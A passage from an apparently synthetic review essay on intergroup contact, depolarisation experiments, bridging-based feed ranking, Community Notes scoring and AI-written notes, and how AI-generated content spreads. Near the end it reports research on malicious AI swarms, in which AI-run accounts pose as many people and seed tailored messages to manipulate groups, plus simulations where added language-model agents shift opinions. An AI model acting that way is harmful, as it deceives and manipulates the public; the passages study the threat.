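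The 49-point figure partly reflects teams that stayed together. But 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood, so some players sought out new cross-group ties.

The conditions were unusually favourable. Muslims made up only about a quarter of each mixed squad, a proportion that Mousa and the coaches chose to keep Christians comfortable, and all the Muslim players had themselves fled Islamic State. The teams without Muslim members played in the same leagues, so the experiment compares having Muslims as team-mates with meeting them as opponents or seeing them play. Mousa also ran a separate league with no Muslims. Its players showed less tolerance towards strangers than those on mixed teams, but Mousa had not assigned teams to that league at random.

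Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) separates the effects of cooperation and rivalry more clearly. Lowe recruited 1,261 young Indian men from different castes and assigned some of them to month-long cricket leagues, randomizing whether each player's team was mixed and which castes he played against. According to the summary in VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, having teammates from other castes increased cross-caste friendships and trade efficiency, while facing opponents from other castes reduced both.

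This is a problem for every model of opinion described so far, because none accounts for whether two people are cooperating or competing. In Lowe's leagues, the same two men could have become friends or kept their distance depending on whether they were on the same team. Two networks with the same mixing share could therefore develop in opposite directions if cross-group ties involved cooperation in one and competition in the other.

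A field experiment in India by Anujit Chakraborty, Arkadev Ghosh, Matt Lowe and Gareth Nellis, also summarised by VoxDev, compared meeting many people from the other group with getting to know one of them well. Meeting many people corrected false ideas about the other group, while sustained contact with one person created social and economic ties. Neither fully changed how participants treated the group as a whole. The result resembles the trade-off between variety and volume that Aral and Van Alstyne found in email, except that here people gain a more accurate picture of a group.

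False ideas about the other side may also explain why a short conversation can reduce hostility. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports an experiment in which conversations between supporters of different parties reduced polarisation, but less when the two people disagreed. People tend to overestimate how extreme the other party's supporters are, so many will meet someone who unexpectedly agrees with them. If this explains the effect, these conversations work more by revealing common ground than by exposing people to opposing arguments, and they would help least where the two groups really are far apart.

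### Mixed networks and a graph of sea ice

The experiment closest to the two-group model changed the make-up of a whole network. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked 2,400 Americans, half conservative and half liberal, to use a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* reports that many people, especially conservatives, had misread the graph as showing that the ice would increase.

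Participants gave an answer and then had two chances to revise it. They had one minute for each attempt and earned more for greater accuracy. Those in the control groups worked alone. The others were in networks of 40 people, 20 from each side, where each person had four random contacts and saw those contacts' average answer before revising. The random contacts made the mixing share about 0.5. Some of these networks also displayed the logos of the two main parties, and others showed each contact's political leaning.

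Before any contact, 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals correctly forecast a decline. By the final answer, 88.3% of conservatives in mixed networks without party cues did so, compared with 71.3% in five other all-conservative networks, the closest case to a mixing share of zero. Liberals did about equally well in mixed and all-liberal networks.

These figures support the averaging model when people are paid to answer a factual question accurately. They also show that mixing helped the group that started less accurate, though conservatives did not start out more accurate than liberals on any question in the experiment. But conservatives finished well above the liberals' starting rate. The averaging itself probably contributed to this, because an average of four estimates is less likely to point in the wrong direction than a single one. The comparison with the all-conservative networks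 is weaker than the rest because there were only five of them and they ran as separate trials.

Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that party cues reduce this kind of learning. The evidence is strongest for the direction of the forecasts. The table instead shows how much people's error fell on average between their first and last answers, in millions of square kilometres of ice.

| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
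|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no party cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mixed network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed network, contacts' leanings shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives' errors fell by almost the same amount in all three mixed networks. Only those in the network without cues did significantly better than people working alone, but the p-values were close (0.05, against 0.12 in the other two). Liberals' errors fell most when they could see their contacts' leanings, although one unusual network pulls down their average in the condition without cues. The conclusion has better support among conservatives who began with the wrong trend. They corrected their forecasts significantly more than people working alone only when there were no party cues.

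Party symbols may therefore make people discount what the other side thinks, but they did not make people move away from it, contrary to the assumption in Szwabiński and Weron's model. Takács and colleagues also found no such movement in experiments that left out party identity. The network experiment lasted five minutes, so it cannot show whether anyone still read the graph correctly the next day.

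### How quickly the effects fade

Most treatments against partisan hostility work at first and then wear off. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies in the United States. The treatments included conversations with opponents, corrections of false ideas about them and appeals for civility by party leaders. On average, they improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week and almost nothing remained after two weeks.

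Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood then ran two large experiments of their own to test whether stronger treatment would help. In the first, some of the 3,500 participants received several treatments at once. In the second, some of the more than 5,000 participants received repeated treatments as "booster shots". Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. Short-term effects are easier to produce, and Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, had already found many treatments that reduced hostility.

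Boosters might add so little because most of the improvement fades between treatments. Suppose each weekly treatment improves feelings by 5.4 points and three quarters of any improvement fades before the next one. The total just after the second treatment is 5.4 + 1.35, or 6.75 points, and more weekly treatments would never raise it above 7.2.

The fading is evidence against pure averaging, in which any gap that contact has closed stays closed when contact stops. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts a relapse because people keep some attachment to their first opinion. Suppose that attachment has a weight of 0.2, and an experiment raises the mixing share from 0.05 to 0.25 for long enough to cut the lasting gap from 71% of its original size to 33%. When the experiment ends, the gap grows back towards 71%, and about three quarters of the improvement is gone after four rounds. This is an analogy,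 because the model describes opinions and the 77 treatments targeted feelings. But Broockman and Kalla's viewers seem to have followed the same course. Broockman told The College Fix that they returned to Fox News and their earlier political beliefs once the payments stopped.

Mousa's footballers were still training with Muslims six months after their league ended. The league gave them people to keep playing with, so contact continued without the experimenter, whereas the Fox viewers had no reason to keep watching CNN. In terms of the two-group model, Mousa produced a lasting rise in the mixing share in some teams, while most other experiments raised it for only a few minutes or weeks. However, Mousa's results do not show that warmer feelings lasted as long as the joint training. Dartmouth reports that Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood consider treatments based on genuine dialogue the most effective,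 though hard to provide on a large scale.

Even a three-month experiment is short compared with a lifetime among similar people. Nyhan and colleagues note that their study could not detect any effects that years of Facebook use had already had on participants' views, and that seeing less like-minded content might not undo the effects of having seen more. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives a reason to expect this, because in it people keep returning to their first opinion. Family, school and neighbourhood help form that opinion, while an experiment with adults changes only their current contacts. An experiment that fails to change their views is therefore weak evidence that growing up in a homogeneous group had no effect on them.

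## Ranking and recommending content across group lines

Each of the experiments on cross-group exposure changed what people saw or whom they met for at most a few tens of thousands of participants. A social media platform can change contact between groups for all its users at once. It can suggest whom to follow or befriend, which alters the mixing share μ. It can also choose which posts people see, which alters what passes between groups even if no ties change.

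### Suggesting contacts

Platforms often suggest people who share friends with the user, and the LinkedIn experiments showed that such suggestions affect which ties people form. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated how these suggestions affect opinions. Favouring people with many shared friends produced tight-knit communities whose opinions could diverge, even though nobody in the model was trying to avoid disagreement. In populations where contact with an out-group moves some people's opinions closer to that group's and others' further away, suggesting people with few shared friends made opinions more moderate.

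In the two-group model, the effect of suggestions on mixing depends on how heavily the platform weights shared friends. Suppose everyone has 18 contacts in their own group and two in the other. Two people in the same group then have, on average, about 4.6 times as many shared friends as two people in different groups (18² + 2² = 328, against 2 × 18 × 2 = 72). If the platform suggests strangers in proportion to the number of shared friends, about 18% of its suggestions cross between the groups, compared with 10% of existing ties, so mixing rises. If it suggests them in proportion to the square of the number of shared friends, about 5% cross, and mixing falls.

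This calculation is rough, but a fuller simulation leads to a similar conclusion. In the model in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026), every user accepts one suggested contact per round, drops an existing one at random and is then influenced by their contacts' opinions. With random suggestions everyone would end up on the same side, so any lasting split comes from how the platform chooses its suggestions. When suggestions depended mainly on shared friends, opinions split only if the weight given to shared friends rose more than proportionally with their number. The split was then between one large community and many small ones opposed to it. When suggestions depended mainly on similar opinions, users split more easily and more widely, into two camps of about equal size with no ties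 between them.

If suggestions already depended strongly on similar opinions, adding a weak preference for shared friends kept the camps connected and made opinions less extreme. This preference worked best when the number of shared friends was raised to a power below 0.4, which makes someone with four shared friends less than 1.8 times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. Such suggestions are close to random, so some of the benefit may come from randomness rather than shared friends.

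Neither study observed real users, who can refuse suggested contacts. Twitter users in Mosleh and colleagues' experiment favoured accounts that shared their party, so if a platform suggested more cross-party contacts, users would probably turn many of them down.

### Posts that both sides like

Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and comments. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) instead proposed favouring content that reduces division. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. In its simplest form, a bridging ranker favours posts that get good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other.

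A bridging ranker favours posts that both groups like, which is different from showing people opposing views. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B like one post, 10% of A and 90% of B like a second, and 60% of each group like a third. Ranking by engagement puts the first post at the top for members of A. The automated accounts in Bail and colleagues' experiment did something closer to showing them the second. A bridging ranker that scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group shows everyone the third, whichever group its author belongs to.

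Ovadya and Thorburn stress that bridging does not aim to make everyone believe the same things. A post might correct readers' idea of what the other side thinks without changing their own opinions. This may also be how short conversations between supporters of different parties reduce hostility.

According to Nieman Lab, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) have both used the core idea, though not in their main feeds. X uses it in its Community Notes programme to choose which fact-checks appear under posts.

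### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Everyone on X can see a note only if an algorithm finds that raters with different viewpoints support it. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, describe the formula that the algorithm fits to the ratings:

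predicted rating = b + l + h + r × n.

Here b is a baseline for all ratings, l is the rater's leniency, h is the note's general helpfulness, r is the rater's position and n is the note's position. The algorithm infers the positions from which notes each rater rates favourably, without using anyone's stated politics. In practice, the positions correspond closely to left and right.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and two raters of average leniency (l = 0) have positions of +1 and −1. If the first rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, then

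1 = 0.5 + h + n

0 = 0.5 + h − n.

Adding the two equations gives h = 0, so n = 0.5, and the formula attributes all the support to the note's position. If both raters give the note 1, h is 0.5 and n is 0. Extra supporters on one side don't change the first result. If nine raters at +1 like a note and one at −1 dislikes it, the note has 90% approval, but its helpfulness is still 0.

Real ratings are less evenly spread. If everyone who has rated a note is at +1 and likes it, any values of h and n that add up to 0.5 fit equally well. To choose between them, the algorithm adds a penalty of 0.15h² + 0.03n². The penalty is smallest when h = 0.08 and n = 0.42, so one-sided support raises a note's score only slightly.

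The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings showing no helpfulness at all. If a note's k real ratings are on average s higher than the rest of the formula predicts, then

h = s × k / (k + 8.97).

X publishes a note if h is at least 0.40, n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks. A note counts as not helpful if h is −0.08 or lower, and needs more ratings if h is between the two thresholds.

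| Number of ratings, k | Average surplus needed, s |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

With a baseline of 0.5, a note that everyone likes has a surplus of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to pass. A lower baseline would let it pass with fewer. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model for notes with few ratings. Oddly, the formula also allows a favourable rating with a surplus below 0.40 to pull a note that has only just passed the threshold back under it.

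### Effective notes that arrive late

A published note reduces a post's spread. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite one study that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Another found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. In a third, people trusted notes more than generic warnings because notes explain what is wrong with the particular post.

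But notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites, and by then about 80% of the engagement has usually happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, total engagement falls by only about 9%.

X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta has reported 6% for its own version. Disagreement between the two sides only partly explains these low rates. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed the main algorithm's other tests but scored below 0.40, and found that a third would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among those old enough for Laprevotte to see their full history, 44% received no further ratings that counted after the first day.

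Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger. On past data, this rule published 75% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. Raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's algorithm published. When both methods published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier, which is a small gain compared with a delay of 26 hours.

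### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and the rating form labels those written by AI. By mid-November, the most prolific contributor was an AI account with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). According to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator. In June, a single system, the Community Writer built by Miller and colleagues, wrote 52%.

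Much of what AI writers contributed added to human-written notes rather than replacing them. The number of notes published per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by AI.

It is harder to tell whether AI writes better notes than humans do. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, and notes on those posts may be more likely to be published whoever writes them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes,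 which is twice the general rate for human notes. This suggests that the choice of posts explains much of the gap R Street found.

Li and Bakker's AI notes were also at a disadvantage because they usually went up after the human ones and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes came out slightly ahead, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

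Human raters make the final decision, but they can choose only among the notes they are shown. X's team trained parts of the Community Writer to predict which notes raters will find helpful, and the system can delete its own notes after as few as three ratings if they look likely to fail. A few such systems now strongly influence which corrections raters can approve.

### Objections to ranking by agreement

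Requiring agreement between groups doesn't ensure accuracy, because both groups can share a mistake and either can reject a fact that embarrasses it. In defence of the system, Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The study is good evidence about those notes, but it doesn't count the accurate notes that the algorithm withheld. R Street found that X published only 5.7% of human notes on political topics. Some of the rest were surely poor, but a true note that only one side accepts would also go unpublished. Requiring agreement is therefore probably better at keeping false notes out than at letting true ones through on divisive subjects.

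The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Ovadya and Thorburn's work raises a second worry, that bridging may amplify mainstream views at the expense of minorities. The Community Notes formula gives some protection, since the lone dissenter in the example above held the helpfulness score at 0. But the algorithm infers only one scale, the main divide among its raters, and protects a minority only if it sits at one end of that scale. Suppose a small religious group makes up 5% of raters on the left and 5% on the right, and its members object to a note that everyone else likes. With a baseline of 0.5, the note's surplus is 0.45, and it passes once it has 72 ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single dimension to avoid reading too much into limited data, and that it expects to add more as the data grow.

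Raters can also coordinate. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with over 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to vote down a note that had already reached helpful status. The note lost that status after about a day. This might have happened anyway as more ratings came in, but the same investigation found at least 20 other such appeals from that channel and one other. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could suppress the notes they targeted. Raters can also build a false record of rating like the other side, so that their support looks like cross-party agreement.

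Such analyses may leave out some of X's defences. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies manipulation of the core formula and lists several defences outside its scope, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings before a note appears. The waiting period makes manipulation harder but delays notes further.

### Reordering whole feeds

Community Notes affects only posts that someone considers misleading. To test changes to the whole feed without a platform's help, researchers have used browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. Piccardi and co-authors (2025) did this on X for ten days, moving posts they considered polarising further down the feed. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank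 by the equivalent of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American presidential election. For up to six months, a browser extension either reordered each participant's feeds using one of five rankings or left them unchanged. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers.

| Ranking | What it did | Fall in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
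|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | No clear effect |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear effect |
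| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings | 0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap in warmth by about 1.5 points. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The effect is about as small as Levy's, and the overall result is only just statistically significant, but its direction and rough size are consistent across the three experiments. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

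The researchers conclude that bridging content can reduce polarisation. The evidence for bridging-based ranking in the narrower sense is weaker. Diverse Approval came closest to it but had no clear effect by itself. It favoured posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would like, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from people. One of the two rankings with a clear effect added news, and the other moved hostile posts down as well as constructive ones up. The differences between rankings could still be due to chance, as all five estimates pointed towards less polarisation.

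The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that made the same change on all devices might have a larger effect. Writers and politicians might also post differently if constructive posts reached more people. The effects of most treatments against partisan hostility fade within two weeks, but a platform can leave a new ranking in place. Stray and colleagues did not report what happened after the extension stopped.

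Platforms might fear that posts acceptable to everyone will be too bland to keep people's attention. Diverse Approval avoided one form of this problem by replacing political posts only with other political posts, not with pictures of pets, for example, but it still reduced the time people spent on X. Across all five rankings, however, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, 0.37 less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

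### Platforms with simulated users

Browser extensions are costly to build and can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to find out in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by filling an artificial platform with users run by a large language model. Each user had an invented personality and could post, repost and follow others. This simple arrangement was enough to produce groups of like-minded users, a small elite that got most of the attention, and outsized influence for politically extreme users.

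Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including bridging algorithms and hidden like and repost counts. Boosting diverse views helped little, possibly because it changes what users see but not the ties through which they repost. If those ties are mostly within groups, a post from another group may reach some users but spread no further.

The result depends on whether the simulated users behave like real people. A simulation can reproduce a familiar pattern for the wrong reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about echo chambers and partisan quarrels, so they may reproduce stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Personalities generated by one model may also vary less than real users do. The simulation does not contradict Stray and colleagues' experiment, which measured how people felt about the other party rather than who followed whom. Researchers could test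 simulated users by giving them the same five rankings and comparing their responses with those of the real participants.

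## How AI-generated content reaches different communities

Generative AI lets people produce new posts with almost no effort, whereas ranking systems only choose among posts that already exist. Someone with a message for two groups can have a model write a version for each, instead of writing one version and hoping it spreads from one group to the other.

### Where AI-generated content is common

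In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched for machine-written comments posted from 2022 to 2024 in 51 popular subreddits (communities on Reddit). Their detector compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more, and they left out short comments because detectors are unreliable on them. This left 9 million comments.

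| Type of community | Subreddit with the highest monthly share | Machine-written comments in that month |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | 8.46% |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | 6.33% |
| Chit-chat | r/funny | 3.13% |
| Discussion | r/politics | 1.28% |

These figures are peaks, and most subreddits had much less machine-written content in most months. Support groups on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had hardly any. Only about 2% of active users posted machine-written comments, and these made up 10% to 40% of what those users wrote.

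The differences between communities are more reliable than the estimated levels of AI-generated content, because lowering the detector's cut-off from 99% to 95% doubles the overall estimate. The figure for r/teenagers is also doubtful, because the detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they suspect that older text generators produced them. But repetitive spam typed by people is also easy to predict, so the detector may have flagged some of these comments by mistake.

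Question-and-answer communities do not always attract more AI text than others. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in informational communities relative to the others.

Two companies that sell AI detectors have published more recent figures from posts scanned by users of their browser extensions. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 13.8% of about a million posts as AI-generated. The share was over 40% for long LinkedIn posts but 4.4% for Reddit as a whole, where Pangram flagged 11.6% of opening posts and under 2% of replies. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Cui (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 18% of posts from July to October 2026, including 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook,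 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit. Both companies benefit from concern about AI content, and people who install a detector may see more of it than most. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much the average user sees, but both companies found far more AI content on LinkedIn than on Reddit.

Across the web, AI text is most common on obscure sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detectors' errors. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central, such as the sites of small businesses and clubs.

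Estimates also depend on where researchers look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the results on TikTok contained AI imagery, compared with a few per cent on Instagram. But in a nearly complete sample of TikTok posts from 24 hours, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) found that 0.5% carried the platform's AI label. Missing labels explain part of the gap, since about half of the AI videos in the hashtag study had none. The choice of topics probably explains more, since Stanusch and colleagues picked their hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral.

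### Who shares it, and how much

On X, a small share of users posted most of the AI content about the 2024 American presidential election. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million posts from July to September 2024 and classed about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts as AI-generated. About 3% of the users who shared text posted 80% of the AI text, and 10% of those who shared images posted 80% of the AI images. The 1.4% figure for text is uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human posts would produce most of it.

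Chen and colleagues also checked the political leanings of the accounts whose AI posts were reposted most. Among those with a clear affiliation, 64 image accounts leaned right and 24 left, while 77 text accounts leaned right and 74 left. AI images may therefore have circulated more on the right. But Chen and colleagues did not report the balance among influential accounts that shared ordinary images, which could be just as uneven. They also did not study who saw the AI content.

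In the TikTok search results, users sent AI videos to other people about 15% more often than other videos. This is a correlation among posts that were already prominent, and users may have sent the AI videos mostly to like-minded friends.

Evidence on engagement is mixed. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) compared LinkedIn posts with other posts by the same author. Posts that scored 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of AI use received 1.5% more reactions and comments. AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to respond, and features like these accounted for 92% of the association. An author might therefore gain as much engagement by writing longer posts without AI.

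La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments on Reddit in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found no reliable difference in 76, and machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. These comparisons did not account for the comment's topic or the author's popularity. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that AI images about the American election drew less engagement, while the meme format drew more. In *Designed to Spread* (2025), 100 X users compared original posts with AI-revised versions and said they would rather share the revised version 62% of the time.

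AI can apparently make some posts a little more appealing, but a popular post may still circulate only within one group. None of these studies measured whether the extra attention came from outside the author's group.

### Images that mostly stayed in one subreddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, counted how many communities images reached on Reddit. They collected 5,660 image posts from five subreddits, including r/politics, r/conservative and r/conspiracy, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades, mostly sets of posts containing the same image. They report that AI images reached 1.106 communities on average, but according to their detailed figures, this average applies only to images flagged as both AI-generated and misinformation.

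| Images flagged as | Average posts per cascade | Average depth | Average number of subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 1.32 | 1.001 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 4.13 | 1.000 |
| Misinformation only | 2.58 | 1.58 | 1.009 |
| Both | 26.96 | 25.96 | 1.106 |

Images flagged only as AI-generated therefore almost never left the subreddit where they started. Every cascade includes at least one subreddit, so even in the last row, at most 11% of cascades can have reached a second.

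The depth figures look more dramatic because of how they were calculated. Depth should measure how many times an image passed from one person to the next. When a repost did not name its source, Chauhan and colleagues linked it to the most recent earlier post of the same image, which turns any series of such reposts into a chain. If 26 people each copied an image directly from the first post, the true depth would be 1, but this method would give 26. In every row, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if all the cascades were chains, so it adds no information about how the images spread.

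Some of the labels are also questionable. The posts flagged only as AI-generated were 1,313 days old on average, so a typical one dates from around the start of 2022, before AI image generators were widely available.

### Seeding both groups at once

Content doesn't need to cross between groups if its producer can post it in each of them. The optimal-mixing equation shows what this would change, although the result is an inference from a model that no one has tested on real groups. Nematzadeh and colleagues put all the seeds in A, so B depended on cross-group ties. Suppose that the same share of each group are seeds instead. The two groups are then identical, so the share that has adopted, ρ, is the same in both. The probability that any given contact has adopted becomes

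q = (1 − μ)ρ + μρ = ρ.

A contact in the other group is as likely to have adopted as one in a person's own group, so the mixing share μ, which reflects how many ties cross between the groups, no longer matters. The table applies this to people who have 20 contacts on average and adopt once 40% of their contacts have.

| Seeds | No cross-group ties | μ = 0.22 | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% of A, none of B | Only A fills | Both fill | Neither fills |
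| 17% of each group | Neither fills | Neither fills | Neither fills |
| 34% of each group | Both fill | Both fill | Both fill |

The top two rows use the same number of seeds. Dividing them equally between the groups leaves a typical person with 3.4 seeds among 20 contacts, which is too few in either group. If everyone has exactly 20 contacts, adoption stalls at about 19%. With 34% of each group as seeds, adoption rises to 58%, then 98%, then nearly 100%, even if no tie connects the groups.

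A producer would not need to seed as many as 34%. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that, in separate groups, seeding 20% of a group failed but seeding 26% spread the content to the whole group, so the tipping point lies between the two. Seeding both groups therefore takes between 20% and 26% of the whole population, compared with 17% or less when all the seeds are in one group and the groups have the right amount of mixing. Bridges reduce the number of seeds needed, but a producer who can easily add more seeds can do without them. For simple contagion, a few seeds in each group may be enough.

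But generating more text does not by itself add seeds, because a seed in this model is someone's contact, and a language model can write a million posts without gaining a follower. Even 17% is a large share of people to seed with one item. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 5.5% of users who posted text had shared any AI-generated text, let alone the same text.

### A different version for each group

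AI also makes it easier to give each group its own version of a message. A campaign against a new road could stress wildlife to one group and taxes to the other. People might need less confirmation before adopting a tailored version, since Centola and Macy suggested that they need more when a story comes from someone socially distant. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could fit misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions, and could do so in ways that keep communities apart.

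Whether cross-group ties help such a campaign depends on whether the versions reinforce each other. If both ask people to sign the same petition, a signature in one group may encourage people in the other, and μ drops out as before. But if people in A are persuaded only by contacts who share A's version, then

q_A = (1 − μ)ρ_A,

and μ matters again. With 34% of each group as seeds and no cross-group ties, both versions still spread everywhere. Under random mixing, half of a typical person's contacts are in the other group and do not count, so only 3.4 of the 20 are useful seeds and neither version spreads. Incompatible versions therefore do best when groups are separate. Cross-group ties would also help people notice that the campaign was telling their neighbours something different.

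### Accounts that pose as several contacts

A single system running ten accounts that seem to belong to ten people might meet a threshold that one account could not. Schroeder and colleagues call such a system a malicious AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, vary their tone and adapt to people's responses. By posting the same claim in separate communities, a swarm could make it seem that people on both sides agree with it.

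Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and offer no new data. They discuss a human-run campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016. Its reach was narrow, with 1% of users seeing 70% of the content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits that held back such operations.

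The number of fake accounts needed depends on the kind of threshold. Suppose someone has 20 real contacts, none of whom has adopted. If this person needs eight adopting contacts, eight fake accounts are enough. If the threshold is 40% of all contacts, it takes 14, because each fake account also adds to the total. This works only if the person accepts all of them as contacts and the platform doesn't remove them. Twitter blocked the eight accounts in Mosleh and colleagues' experiment after two days.

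In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a campaign. They gave 200 language-model agents the opinions of real Reddit users, added 80 agents that always argued for a minority position, and let them all discuss a topic for 50 rounds. The table shows how many of the 200 held the promoted position at the end.

| Position the added agents promoted | Without them | With them |
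|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On abortion, He and colleagues also varied the number of added agents. Five or 20 had no detectable effect, but 40 did. In another simulation, with a population of 50, a single added agent raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Exposure may therefore have mattered more than the number of agents, and a platform that promotes one account widely could have the same effect as a swarm of accounts.

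Every simulated person was a language model. He and colleagues checked that the agents' opinions changed over time much as the Reddit users' had, but they did not test whether real people would respond to such a campaign as the agents did. The results show that the mechanism can work in a simulation, but the percentages are not forecasts.

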